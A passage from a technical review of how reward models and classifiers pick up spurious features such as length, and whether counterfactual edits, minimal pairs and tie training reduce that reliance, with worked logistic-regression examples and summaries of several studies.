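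Joshi and He's explanation is that an edit can hide useful features as well as spurious ones. Suppose the premise describes a lady beside her two children, who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children near her are eating something. A worker turns the entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, as "horror" does in the film reviews, so the classifier learns to ignore it. It will then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three". Joshi and He prove that, for a linear model, training with the edits increases error if they change too small a part of the useful information.

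They tested this by sorting the SNLI edits by type and training RoBERTa on each set in the table. Every set has 1,400 examples. The first contains no edits, and half the examples in each of the others are edits of a single type.

| Edits in the training set | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: number changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
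| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Models trained on replaced or inserted words improved on the type of edit they had seen and got worse on the others. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, transferred better. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400, so the range of edits matters separately from their number.

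Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. In SNLI, negation in the hypothesis already correlated with contradiction, and adding the edits raised the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation. One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Models trained with the edits scored 49.6% on this test, compared with 57.5% for models trained without them. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness.

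Counterfactual data causes a different kind of harm when the edited feature is only part of what should decide the label. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, studied classifiers for sexism and hate speech. An editor can often make a sexist post harmless by changing the words that refer to women. Training on such edits teaches the classifier that these words matter, but not that most posts containing them are harmless. On tweets that mention gender, BERT wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless ones when trained only on original posts, and 37% when the training data included edited posts.

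The same model missed far fewer sexist tweets (33% instead of 64%) and its overall score improved, but it flagged more posts in general, including harmless posts about gender, which may include reports of abuse. For hate speech, false alarms rose from 36% to 43% on tweets but fell from 24% to 8% on HateCheck, a purpose-built test. Sen and colleagues suggest that edits to emotional words caused the fall by teaching the model that sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" are harmless. Edits aimed directly at identity terms caused the most false alarms on HateCheck, and mixing them with other types of edit reduced the number.

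### Edits written by language models

If range is the difficulty, cheap edits from a language model might solve it, but early attempts did not. Kaushik and colleagues tried four automatic methods for reversing the sentiment of a review. BERT trained with the results scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% with original reviews alone and 83.3% with human edits.

The later *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) let a model make larger and more varied changes, and in some settings its edits worked better than minimal edits by people. The amount of edited data also matters. In *CREST* (2023), machine-written edits equal to 4% of a film-review dataset improved accuracy on every unfamiliar dataset tested, but accuracy began to fall when the share reached 85%.

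Román Jaimes used GPT-5-mini to counter patterns that crowd workers had left in SNLI. He selected pairs whose hypotheses contained phrases that hinted at the label, such as "nobody is", and had the model edit the premise so that a different label applied. He kept only the edits that two language models both approved. In the final set, each phrase was equally likely to appear with its usual label or another one. A small classifier had labelled both versions of a pair correctly 63.5% of the time, and further training on 14,631 edits and their originals raised this to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, but only to 88.4% when he added an equal number of ordinary pairs to the training data. The test edits were made by the same procedure as the training edits, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of edit.

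Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, tested on edits from a different source than the training edits. Three open language models wrote the training edits, and the classifier was a multilingual version of BERT. On ordinary English inference pairs, accuracy rose by one to three points, though the edits also doubled the amount of training data. On Kaushik's human-written edits, accuracy was 38% before the training edits were added and between 26% and 38% afterward. Guessing would give about 33%, and the scores move in steps of two points, which suggests a test of only about 50 examples. This is therefore weak evidence of harm, and it shows no improvement. On human edits in a topic-classification task, the English scores rose in every case, by 2 to 18 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the mixed results to faulty edits. Sometimes the language model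 returned the text unchanged, or just added "not" without changing the correct label.

### From one text to two

Contrast sets can be used for reward models with little change, and RM-Bench already includes some pairs of this kind. The training results apply only in part, because the loss is different.

Suppose a favourable opinion adds 1 point to a review's score, an unfavourable one subtracts 1, and the word "horror" also subtracts 1. A negative horror review scores −2, and the same review edited to be positive scores 0. If a classifier turns each score into the probability of a positive label, its loss is 0.13 on the original and 0.69 on the edit, or 0.82 in total. If "horror" had no weight, the scores would be −1 and 1, and the total loss would be 0.63. Training on both texts therefore pushes the weight on "horror" towards zero.

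If the same texts form a preference pair with the positive one chosen, "horror" cancels out of the margin because both texts contain it, as length did in the pasta example. The margin is 2 and the loss 0.13 with or without the spurious weight, so training on the pair does not directly change that weight. A minimal pair therefore lacks the mechanism that made edited reviews useful to a classifier.

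For the same reason, one of the harms is weaker in reward models. A classifier that sees "two" with both labels learns to ignore it, but a reward model that sees "two" in both responses learns nothing about it. Minimal pairs with a narrow range of edits should therefore leave other useful features alone, unless they replace pairs that would have taught those features. But if every edit inserts a wrong date, the pairs still train the reward model only to check dates, not to judge an argument. The model may also give the edited feature too much weight, as the sexism classifiers did with words about women.

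The direction of editing matters more for preference pairs. Kaushik's workers turned positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, so signs of editing did not predict the label, even though BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. If someone builds minimal pairs by damaging good answers, the edited response is always the rejected one, so any trace of editing predicts the label.

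## What can minimal pairs do to a reward model in theory?

Developers usually add constructed pairs to ordinary preference data instead of training on them alone, so minimal pairs have to work alongside pairs in which the better response is often the longer one. Moya and colleagues analyse how ordinary pairs affect a model whose score is a weighted sum of features. They wrote their equations for ordinary pairs and ties, but the equations also apply to minimal pairs.

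### How ordinary pairs give length a weight

Take one causal feature, content, and one spurious feature, length. For each pair, let C be the content of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let L be the same difference in length. If the model gives content the weight *a* and length the weight *b*, its margin is

m = aC + bL.

A training step on the pair changes *a* in proportion to (1 − σ(m))C and *b* in proportion to (1 − σ(m))L. Both weights start at zero, where 1 − σ(m) is ½ for every pair, so the first step changes *b* in proportion to E[L], the average length difference. If chosen responses are longer on average, the first step gives length a positive weight.

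Later steps could undo this. To find out where training ends, Moya and colleagues assume that the margins are small and replace the curve 1 − σ(m) with the straight line ½ − m/4. The weights stop moving when the average change is zero, which for a reward model gives

aE[C²] + bE[CL] = 2E[C]

aE[CL] + bE[L²] = 2E[L]

and therefore

b = 2(E[C²]E[L] − E[CL]E[C]) / (E[C²]E[L²] − E[CL]²).

Length can get a weight in two ways. Moya and colleagues call the first mean spurious bias, which acts through E[L] when chosen responses are longer on average. They call the second correlation leakage, which acts through E[CL] and can give length a weight even if E[L] is zero. That weight is negative when better content tends to come with greater length, because E[CL] is then positive and enters the formula with a minus sign. If good responses tend to be long but chosen responses are no longer on average than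 rejected ones, something must have favoured the shorter responses, so the model learns to penalise length.

Their Theorem 4.1 covers any number of features. If either quantity is non-zero, the spurious weights are "generically" non-zero, meaning they are zero only when the two terms cancel exactly.

In one important exception, length correlates with both the label and content but gets zero weight. Suppose raters ignore length and choose the response with better content 80% of the time, and the better response is longer in 75% of pairs. The chosen response is then longer 65% of the time. If every difference is +1 or −1, the averages are E[C] = 0.6, E[L] = 0.3 and E[CL] = 0.5, so the numerator is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. Exact logistic regression, without the straight-line approximation, also gives length zero weight, because length doesn't help predict the label once content is accounted for.

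Moya and colleagues simulated raters who judged 10,000 pairs by five causal features alone, in data that also included five correlated spurious features. Over 15,000 training steps, the spurious weights rose above the level the formula predicts, then drifted down but were still above that level at the end. Length keeps a substantial weight after full training only if it carries information about the label that the model's measure of content does not already supply. This happens if raters like length, or if length correlates with a kind of quality that the model cannot detect.

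The formula assumes small margins, so it is less reliable when margins are large. The straight line stays within 0.02 of the curve for margins up to 1 and within 0.12 for margins up to 2. A margin of 1 means the model is 73% confident in its choice, so the formula suits a model early in training or one comparing close responses. In the simulations, the formula underestimated the spurious weights when margins grew larger.

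### Why more data of the same kind does not help

An example that exact logistic regression can solve shows both the size of the effect and what happens when the data change. In the ordinary pairs, the chosen response is better in content 80% of the time and longer 70% of the time, independently, and each difference is again +1 or −1. Out of every 100 pairs, the chosen response is

- better and longer in 56;
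- better and shorter in 24;
- worse and longer in 14;
- worse and shorter in 6.

The first and last groups both compare a better, longer response with a worse, shorter one. The better response wins 56 of those 62 comparisons, so training sets the odds e^(a+b) to 56/6, which gives a + b = 2.23. In the other 38 comparisons, the better response is shorter and wins 24 times, so a − b = ln(24/14) = 0.54. The weights are therefore a = 1.39 and b = 0.85. The straight-line formula gives 1.07 and 0.54, both too low because the largest margin here is 2.23.

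Collecting a million pairs from the same source would leave the percentages, and therefore the weights, almost unchanged. Theorem 5.3 states this more generally by splitting the model's shortfall on new data into two parts:

- The **shift term** compares the best weights for the new data with the weights that unlimited training data would produce. It does not depend on the number of training pairs.
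- The **estimation term** compares the weights from unlimited data with those learned from *n* pairs. Apart from a small effect of regularisation, it shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

The theorem assumes that features and weights are bounded and that the new data do not differ too much from the training data. Relying on length does no harm if length predicts the correct choice as well in use as it did in training. In the example, the average margin is then 1.39 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 1.17, but it falls to 0.49 if the correct choice becomes the shorter response 70% of the time.

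Moya and colleagues simulated a reversal of this kind. As they increased the training set from 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on data like the training data rose slightly, while accuracy on the reversed data levelled off just below 50%. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found a similar ceiling when it gave standard reward-learning methods more preference data, and attributed the ceiling to the methods' reliance on spurious features. Moya and colleagues write in their lay summary that more data does not solve the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes.

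### What minimal pairs change

Training on minimal pairs can change the weight a reward model gives to content, *a*, but not the weight it gives to length. Length cancels out of the margin, as in the pasta example, so a model that gives length a weight of 0.85 and then trains only on minimal pairs will still give it 0.85 afterwards. The extra training can increase *a*, which makes length matter less by comparison.

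Rankings depend on the ratio of the weights. With *a* = 1.39 and *b* = 0.85, a response with worse content outranks a better one if it is more than 1.64 units longer, where one unit is the length difference in the example. This threshold rises with *a* and falls with *b*.

The table shows what happens when a developer trains on constructed pairs and ordinary data together. All the numbers come from exact logistic regression.

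| Training data | Weight on content | Weight on length | Length weight as a share of content weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 1.39 | 0.85 | 61% |
| Plus an equal number of minimal pairs, 80% labelled correctly | 1.39 | 0.85 | 61% |
| Plus an equal number of minimal pairs, all labelled correctly | 2.35 | 1.27 | 54% |
| Plus ten times as many minimal pairs, all labelled correctly | 4.42 | 3.10 | 70% |
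| Plus an equal number of aimed pairs, all labelled correctly | 2.21 | 0.03 | 1% |
| Plus twice as many aimed pairs, all labelled correctly | 2.50 | −0.27 | −11% |

Minimal pairs with 80% correct labels have no effect because the content weight that best fits them is ln(80/20) = 1.39, which the model already has.

Error-free labels raise the content weight, *a*. The length weight, *b*, also rises, from 0.85 to 1.27, even though the new pairs contain no information about length. This happens because the chosen response has worse content in 20% of the ordinary pairs. With a higher *a*, the model ranks these pairs wrongly with more confidence, and pairs that the model gets badly wrong produce large training steps. The chosen response is longer in 70% of these pairs, so raising *b* reduces the loss. If *a* were 2.35 and *b* still 0.85, these pairs would push *b* up by an average of 0.057 per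 ordinary pair, while the pairs where the better response won would push it down by only 0.022.

With an equal number of error-free minimal pairs, the content weight grows more than the length weight, and a worse response needs a length advantage of 1.85 units to overtake a better one. With ten times as many, the length weight catches up, and an advantage of 1.42 units is enough, which is less than it took before the developer added any minimal pairs. The straight-line approximation misses this effect. For an equal number of error-free minimal pairs, it predicts that the length weight will fall from 0.54 to 0.43.

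This result depends on the ordinary labels being noisier than the minimal-pair labels. They probably are when raters label the ordinary pairs and an editor makes each minimal pair by deliberately damaging one response.

Aimed pairs change the length weight *b* directly because the better response is the shorter one. Adding 100 of them to the 100 ordinary pairs raises the number of wins for better and shorter responses from 24 to 124. The sum a + b stays at 2.23, while a − b rises to ln(124/14) = 2.18, so *b* falls to 0.03. With 200 aimed pairs, a − b is 2.77 and the model penalises length. About 107 would bring *b* to exactly zero, but a developer would need to know how strongly the ordinary data favour length to calculate that number. In practice, they would have to measure the model's reliance on length and adjust the mixture. The same pairs would not correct a spurious feature they did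 not target.

### When minimal pairs should still help

The example assumes that the model already measures content perfectly and that training runs until the weights stop changing. Minimal pairs can help more when either assumption fails.

The linear analysis takes the features as given, but a reward model may not have a feature that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. A network that does not represent the difference between "lower" and "higher" in the pasta example gives the minimal pair a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69. It has to learn to represent that difference to reduce the loss. On the ordinary pair, it can reduce the loss by rewarding length, without learning anything about boiling points.

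A better representation of content can lower the weight on length. In the earlier example, raters ignore length and choose the better content 80% of the time, and the better response is also the longer one in 75% of pairs. A model that measures content perfectly gives length no weight. If its content feature instead identifies the better response only 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to length, the feature is exactly as informative as length, and logistic regression gives each a weight of 0.52. If minimal pairs raised the feature's accuracy to 95%, retraining on the ordinary pairs would give weights of 1.13 for content and 0.19 for length.

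*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same problem in a simulated reward model whose inputs are an exact measure of length and a noisy measure of content. Length has no effect on preferences in the simulation, yet an ordinary regression gives it a weight of about 0.53. Measuring content more accurately would reduce this weight, and minimal pairs may make that possible.

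Minimal pairs can also help if training stops early. With the same raters, a model that measures content perfectly, and gradient descent with small steps, the length weight starts at zero, rises to about 0.25 and returns to zero as the content weight approaches 1.39. Adding an equal number of minimal pairs, labelled with the same 80% accuracy, lowers the peak length weight to about 0.17, because the content weight grows faster and the model relies less on length as a proxy for content. Reward models often train for only one or a few passes over the data, so training may stop while such a temporary weight is still large.

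Longer training does not always remove a shortcut, even when content determines every label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a linear task in which a stable feature determined the label and the shortcut added no information. Standard training still produced models that depended more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, because it favours large margins even when it is not explicitly set up to maximise them.

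Minimal pairs can shift a reward model's weight from a spurious feature, such as length, to content. Suppose the chosen response is always better by 1 unit of content and longer by 2 units, and the model gives content weight a and length weight b. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1, measured by a² + b², are a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Length gets twice the weight of content because the length difference is twice as large. Now add minimal pairs with the same content difference but no length difference. Only content can give these pairs a margin of 1, so the smallest weights become a = 1 and b = 0.

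With long training on the logistic loss, the weights slowly approach these proportions. The length weight never falls, because every ordinary pair pushes it up, but it becomes negligible relative to the content weight. This is the most favourable case for minimal pairs, and it requires every label to be correct. In the table, noise in the ordinary labels made length useful for prediction, and adding more minimal pairs could not change that.

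### A theorem about ideal edits

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, make a stronger theoretical claim for minimal pairs. Their method, CROME, uses a language model to improve or damage one causal attribute of a response at a time, such as factual accuracy. They prove that, for an idealised version of these edits, the number of spurious features hardly matters.

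The theorem describes each response by *k* causal attributes and *l* spurious ones, each with the value +1 or −1. The true reward depends only on the causal attributes and their pairwise products, and few of these terms matter. The learned reward may also include spurious attributes and products that involve them. Each edit flips one randomly chosen causal attribute and leaves the other causal attributes unchanged. The spurious attributes do not change either, because the theorem assumes that no causal attribute influences them.

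The learner sees the exact difference in true reward for *m* edited pairs. Among all the sets of coefficients that reproduce those differences, it chooses the one with the smallest total absolute size, a form of sparse regression. With high probability, the distance between the learned and true coefficients is at most

constant × T × (4/k + √(8 log(k + l) / m)).

T is the sum of the absolute values of the true coefficients, leaving out the largest ones. The number left out is proportional to *k*. If the true reward has few enough terms, T is zero and the learner recovers the reward exactly. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 requires about twice as many edited pairs to keep the last term the same. The builder would not need to know what the spurious attributes were.

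This result depends on the sparse regression. Every spurious attribute has the same value in both versions of a response, so the edited pairs are compatible with any weight on it. The regression sets that weight to zero because a non-zero weight would add to the total size of the weights without improving the fit. CROME itself trains a neural network with the logistic loss on preference labels, without this sparsity rule. It also trains on all the original pairs, which contain differences in length and are not covered by the theorem.

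The constants are also too large for the theorem to apply to CROME as built. The proof sets aside fewer than k/80 coefficients, which means none for CROME's five causal attributes. The bound then exceeds four times the total size of the true coefficients, while a model that scored every response zero would have an error no larger than that total. Constants in proofs of this kind are often loose, so how the error grows is more informative than its exact value.

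However, that part of the proof has a gap. It treats the average square of each feature difference as close to 1, but only one edit in *k* flips a given causal attribute. The flip changes the attribute by 2, so the average square is 4/*k*. Rescaling the differences to correct this also enlarges correlations that the proof needs to be small. For instance, if nearly all the edited responses are long, the pairs cannot show whether factual errors should always lower the score or only in long responses. The learner could then be wrong about short responses even if every edit was perfect. More varied responses would reduce this problem.

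The assumption about causes fails for some common attributes. A more complete answer usually has to be longer, so even an ideal edit for completeness changes the length. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that real edits can change spurious attributes along with causal ones, and they add ties to the training data partly for this reason.

Suppose a developer adds edited pairs to the worked example, as many as there are ordinary ones. All are labelled correctly, but damaging a response always makes it one unit shorter too. The number of wins for responses that are both better and longer rises from 56 to 156, and the weights become 1.90 for content and 1.36 for length. The weight on length is then 72% of the weight on content, up from 61% before the edits. It would have fallen to 54% if the edits had changed only content. If the better response were longer as often as it was shorter in the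 edited pairs, the edits would not give length this advantage.

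## Do pairs of equally good responses work better than minimal pairs?

Ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, can directly lower the weight on length, while minimal pairs cannot. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds ties to ordinary preference data. The developer either picks the winner of each tie by coin toss or enters the tie twice, once with each response as the winner, and then trains as usual.

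### How a coin toss removes a bias

When a tie enters the data with both labels, its average loss at margin *m* is

½[−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)].

For a tied pair, the loss averaged over both possible labels is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 1.13 at a margin of 2 or −2. It is smallest at zero because moving away from zero adds more loss under one label than it removes under the other. Giving each tie a single random label produces the same average over many ties.

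The model in the worked example gives length a weight of 0.85, so when two tied responses differ by one unit of length, it gives the longer one a 70% chance of winning. Training raises the length weight with a gradient of 0.30 if the coin flip picks the longer response, and lowers it with a gradient of 0.70 if the flip picks the shorter one. The average gradient towards zero is σ(m) − ½, where m is the margin. It is 0.20 here and gets smaller as the margin shrinks.

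The table gives the exact solution of the logistic regression when ties are added to the ordinary pairs of the worked example. The two responses in each tie differ in length by one unit, as in the ordinary pairs.

| Training data | Weight on content | Weight on length | Length weight as a share of content weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 1.39 | 0.85 | 61% |
| Plus an equal number of ties | 1.34 | 0.32 | 24% |
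| Plus twice as many ties | 1.35 | 0.20 | 15% |
| Plus ten times as many ties | 1.38 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Plus an equal number of ties and an equal number of error-free minimal pairs | 2.18 | 0.31 | 14% |

With equal numbers of ties and ordinary pairs, a worse response needs a length advantage of 4.2 units to outscore a better one. It needs 1.64 units with ordinary pairs alone and 1.85 with error-free minimal pairs in place of the ties. Adding more ties moves the length weight closer to zero, but it never reaches zero because the ordinary pairs keep pushing it up.

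Ties cannot replace the other data, because they don't show which response is good. A model that scores wrong answers higher still has the lowest possible loss on ties if it ignores length. A developer might want both kinds of constructed pair, because together, as the last row of the table shows, the minimal pairs raise the content weight, the ties hold the length weight down, and the required length advantage rises to 7 units.

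### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.2 extends this to any number of features, again assuming that the score is a weighted sum and the margins are small. Its measure of reliance is the average square of the spurious features' contribution to the margin, which is b²E[L²] when length is the only spurious feature. Adding ties never increases this quantity, and reduces it if the tied responses differ in the spurious features that the model relies on.

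The theorem also limits the harm done when the correlations change after training. With one spurious feature, the harm is no greater than it would be without ties. With several, the theorem guarantees only that the harm stays within the worst case for ordinary training. The proof also assumes that adding ties does not strengthen the combined effect of mean bias and correlation leakage, the two ways ordinary pairs create spurious weights. This assumption always holds for one spurious feature, but a poor choice of ties could violate it when there are several.

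The theorem limits only the features' combined contribution, so an individual weight can still rise. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 70% of pairs and has more bullet points in 70%, and the two differences have an average product of 0.5. Ignoring content, the straight-line approximation gives each feature a weight of 0.53. Adding an equal number of ties that vary only in length lowers the length weight to 0.23 but raises the bullet-point weight to 0.69, because bullet points now stand in for length. If the added ties instead vary both features independently, both weights fall from 0.53 to 0.32.

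Corollary 6.3 gives the size of the reduction in a simple case, where all spurious features vary equally and independently of one another. If α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, V the average squared difference in a spurious feature within ordinary pairs, and W the same average within ties, then

spurious weights with ties / spurious weights without ties ≤ αV / (αV + (1 − α)W).

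If ties make up 30% of the data and differ in length about as much as ordinary pairs do (W = V), the bound is 70%. If their squared length differences are five times as large, the bound is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or 32%. A few ties with large length differences can therefore lower the bound more than many ties with small ones.

In the worked example, half the data are ties and W = V, so the bound is 50%. The straight-line approximation falls from 0.54 to 0.26, just under half its original value. The exact solution falls by a larger proportion, from 0.85 to 0.32, because many ordinary pairs have large margins and counteract the change only weakly.

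### Experiments with ties

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on artificial data in which they chose the features that determined quality. In linear models, the spurious weights shrank by about the predicted ratio, and the content weights moved roughly four-fifths of the way towards the values they would have had without spurious features. Pairs that were only approximately equal in quality still worked, as long as their quality differences were small compared with their spurious differences.

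They then tested a small neural scoring network whose inputs mixed the causal and spurious features together, using a second network with fixed random weights. The two responses in each tie had the same causal features, but the spurious ones were reversed. When trained on ordinary pairs alone, the scoring network was right about 25% of the time on tests where the spurious correlations were reversed, and increasing the data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%, but only in the larger datasets.

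Even then, the network still relied partly on the spurious features. It was more accurate when they pointed to the better response than when they pointed to the worse one. Ties reduced this gap from about 70 percentage points to 45.

The third test used the hotel task, in which the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct recommends one of two hotels. Moya and colleagues trained it with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs in which better hotels almost always had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff. For the ties, they paired hotels of nearly equal value and gave one the best set of irrelevant attributes and the other the worst. In a weaker version, the irrelevant attributes followed the small remaining difference in value. Ties made up 30% of the data in both versions.

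| Training data | Accuracy, correlation as in training | Accuracy, correlation removed | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Plus ties with strong contrasts | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Plus ties with weak contrasts | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

The models trained with ties also saw more data, which could explain some of the gain. But models trained on equal numbers of the two kinds of tie still differed by almost ten points in the last column, and extra ordinary data had not helped the neural network. In separate runs that varied the share of ties, accuracy under reversal rose by 11.4 points with 10% ties and by 22.3 points with 50%.

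In the table, the model trained on strong contrasts did better when the correlation between irrelevant attributes and quality was reversed than when it was removed. A model that ignored those attributes should do equally well in both cases. Training may have overcorrected, so that the model penalizes some of the attributes, or the test sets may have differed in difficulty. Accuracy with the correlation removed is the safer measure, because a bias in either direction lowers it. That accuracy rose by about nine points, compared with more than 22 under reversal.

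### Choosing the ties that correct most

The push from a tie is proportional to σ(m) − ½, so a tie that the model already scores equally has no effect. *Selective Tie Learning* uses this to get the same benefit from fewer ties:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs alone.
2. Use it to score both responses in every available tie.
3. Keep the ties with the largest margins, ignoring the sign.
4. Train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

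Choosing ties by margin size is a shortcut, because a tie's full effect also depends on its direction. The content weights readjust as the spurious weights move, and some ties increase reliance on spurious features. Calculating the full effect requires a separate measure of reliance and an estimate of the loss's curvature. *Selective Tie Learning* proves that the shortcut is the best rule on average when only the margins are known. The proof assumes that the spurious differences in ties follow a normal distribution with the same correlations as in ordinary pairs. A tie's expected benefit is then proportional to m(σ(m) − ½), which grows with the size of the margin.

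The researchers tried the rule on two tasks with the same Llama model. In a new version of the hotel task, each tie paired a hotel's profile with a copy in which seven irrelevant fields came from another hotel. With 500 ties, selection by margin gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for random selection. The second task used pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, with blue diamond emojis inserted so that the safe response usually had more of them. Each tie paired a safe response with the same response without its emojis. With 500 ties, accuracy was 68.4% for selection by margin and 59.3% for random selection.

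On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as the selection approaches the whole pool, where both methods use the same ties. The more compute-intensive calculation did about as well as the margin rule on hotels and worse on emojis.

Relying less on a spurious feature slightly lowers accuracy where the feature still predicts the winner. In the paper's linear simulation, using all 500 ties lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 86.0% to 84.2%.

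In both language tasks, the two responses in a tie were equally good by construction. If people or models had instead judged which responses were equally good, selecting pairs by margin could backfire. A large margin might mean that one response really is better, in which case the rule would favour misjudged pairs. Randomly labelling those pairs would then reduce the reward model's weight on quality.

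### Labelling ties against the bias

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, use ties that already exist in their data and choose the labels deliberately. They want a language model to recall facts from documents it was trained on. In each pair, the chosen response is a reference answer and the rejected one is the model's own answer to the same question. In one dataset, about two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO still penalises these answers, including their correct facts.

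Their method uses another language model to identify such pairs and then reverses the labels, so that the model's own answer is preferred. If *p* is the share of pairs in which the model's answer is wrong, each reversed pair gets the weight p / (1 − p). For example, if 100 of 300 pairs contain a wrong answer, the other 200 each get a weight of 1/2. The push towards the reference style from the 100 pairs is then cancelled by the push against it from the 200.

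Ordinary pairs initially push the model towards a style. Random labels counteract this push only once the model has begun to rely on that style, whereas reversed labels cancel it from the first step, provided the difference in style is about the same in every pair.

The cancellation may not last. In the worked example, the chosen response is 0.4 units longer on average. Adding an equal number of ties, each weighted 0.4 and with the shorter response always winning, cancels the first update to the length weight. But if training continues until the weights stop changing, length ends up with a weight of −0.30. The content weight grows and accounts for some of the longer responses' wins, so the correction becomes too strong. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their guarantee holds only at the start of training, and they limit how far training moves the model.

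Labels that consistently favor one kind of response can also teach something unintended. The reference answers all ended the same way, so reversing most of the labels taught the model not to stop writing. In early runs, it repeated one sentence up to the length limit. The researchers fixed this by leaving the end-of-text marker out of the loss.

On questions about long stories, the model scored 56.2% before preference training. Its best score was 56.5% with ordinary DPO, 57.3% with a variant that only corrects for length, and 59.2% with reversed labels. Over three runs the reversed-label method averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the gain is modest. The effect was larger on a test of facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for. Accuracy was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after ordinary DPO and 98.2% with reversed labels, in a single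 run. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not try random labels on the same pairs, so these results do not show which way of labelling ties is better.

### Slight preferences and aimed pairs

Proponents of tie training argue against looking harder for the slightly better of two nearly equal responses and training on that preference, because removing a spurious weight requires the response with more of the spurious feature to win half the time. Labeling by coin toss ensures this, while slight preferences achieve it only as the difference in quality approaches zero, when they also provide almost no information about quality.

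Raters are also most likely to fall back on a spurious feature when two responses are close in quality. In the worked example, suppose a rater choosing between equally good responses picks the longer one 70% of the time. The length weight that best fits those choices is ln(70/30) = 0.85, the same weight the ordinary pairs already produce. Adding any number of these pairs would therefore leave the bias unchanged, whereas adding the same pairs with random labels would reduce it.

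Aimed pairs have a stronger effect than ties. In the worked example, an equal number of them removed almost all of the length weight, but too many made the model penalise length. Ties avoid this problem because they stop changing the weight once it reaches zero. They also don't require anyone to name or measure the spurious feature, as long as the responses in some ties differ in it.

The proponents add that ties nearly match aimed pairs when the spurious weight is large, but their comparison counts a tie's two labels as one example. At a margin of 4, the two labels together push the weight down with a force of 0.98 and up with a force of 0.02. The average net push per label is never more than 0.5.

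### Who decides that two responses are equal?

In an online discussion of tie training, one reader objected that weakening a correlation by changing the dataset seemed like cheating, and asked whether the method could handle a practical case, such as the correlation between an answer that looks good to a fallible judge and one that is good. The proponents replied that tie training does change the dataset, but in an especially easy way. Even if every label in the ordinary data is correct, a model can learn to reward looking good. Adding pairs of answers that are equally good but don't look it would reduce the weight the model gives to looking good.

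The proponents of tie training accept that it may be hard in some domains to confirm that two responses are equally good, and that tie training does not make this easier. Nearly equal pairs are enough in their experiments, but those experiments use a formula to compute quality.

The reader also objected that nobody can observe real quality directly. They imagined a quick judge whose ratings correlate with quality at 0.8 and a careful judge whose ratings correlate at 0.95 but who makes some of the same mistakes. A developer could collect pairs that the careful judge rates as ties. The proponents agreed that these ties cannot make a model better than the careful judge, but said they would still reduce the model's reliance on features that fool only the quick judge.

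A small calculation supports both points. Suppose the careful judge treats one unit of length as worth 0.2 units of content. When this judge calls two responses equal, the longer one has slightly worse content, so C = −0.2L. The margin is then aC + bL = (b − 0.2a)L, and the loss is smallest when b = 0.2a. With a content weight a of 1.39, ties would pull the length weight b from 0.85 towards 0.28 but no lower, so the model would inherit the judge's bias.

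The reader still wanted a realistic test before drawing conclusions. *Style-Debiased DPO* comes closest to one because it used a language model to decide which pairs were ties. However, that model could compare each answer with a reference answer and, for the story questions, with the source text, while a judge of open-ended advice usually has neither.

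## Does training on constructed pairs reduce reliance on length and formatting?

Several teams have retrained reward models on constructed pairs and measured how much length or formatting still raised the models' scores. In one experiment, training on a thousand or fewer targeted pairs per feature greatly reduced the models' preference for padding, jargon and vague claims, but also made them reject lists that people like. The evidence for minimal pairs specifically is weaker.

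### Pairs of equal length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tried to make a reward model judge content instead of length. They started from RLHFlow, a collection of about 699,000 preference pairs, and kept those in which the preferred response was clearly longer. For 50,000 of these pairs, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote edited responses of two kinds, about 470,000 of each:

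- versions with the same length but different content, for example with a detail removed or a fact replaced;
- versions with the same content but a different length, made by adding or cutting filler and repetition until they matched the other response in the pair.

An edit of the first kind forms a minimal pair with its original, and training treats the original as the better response. In one example, a reply about a musician calls a record "his fourth studio album", and the edit changes "fourth" to "fifth". Another edit of the same reply adds the titles of two hit songs. Many readers would prefer that version, but training still treats it as worse.

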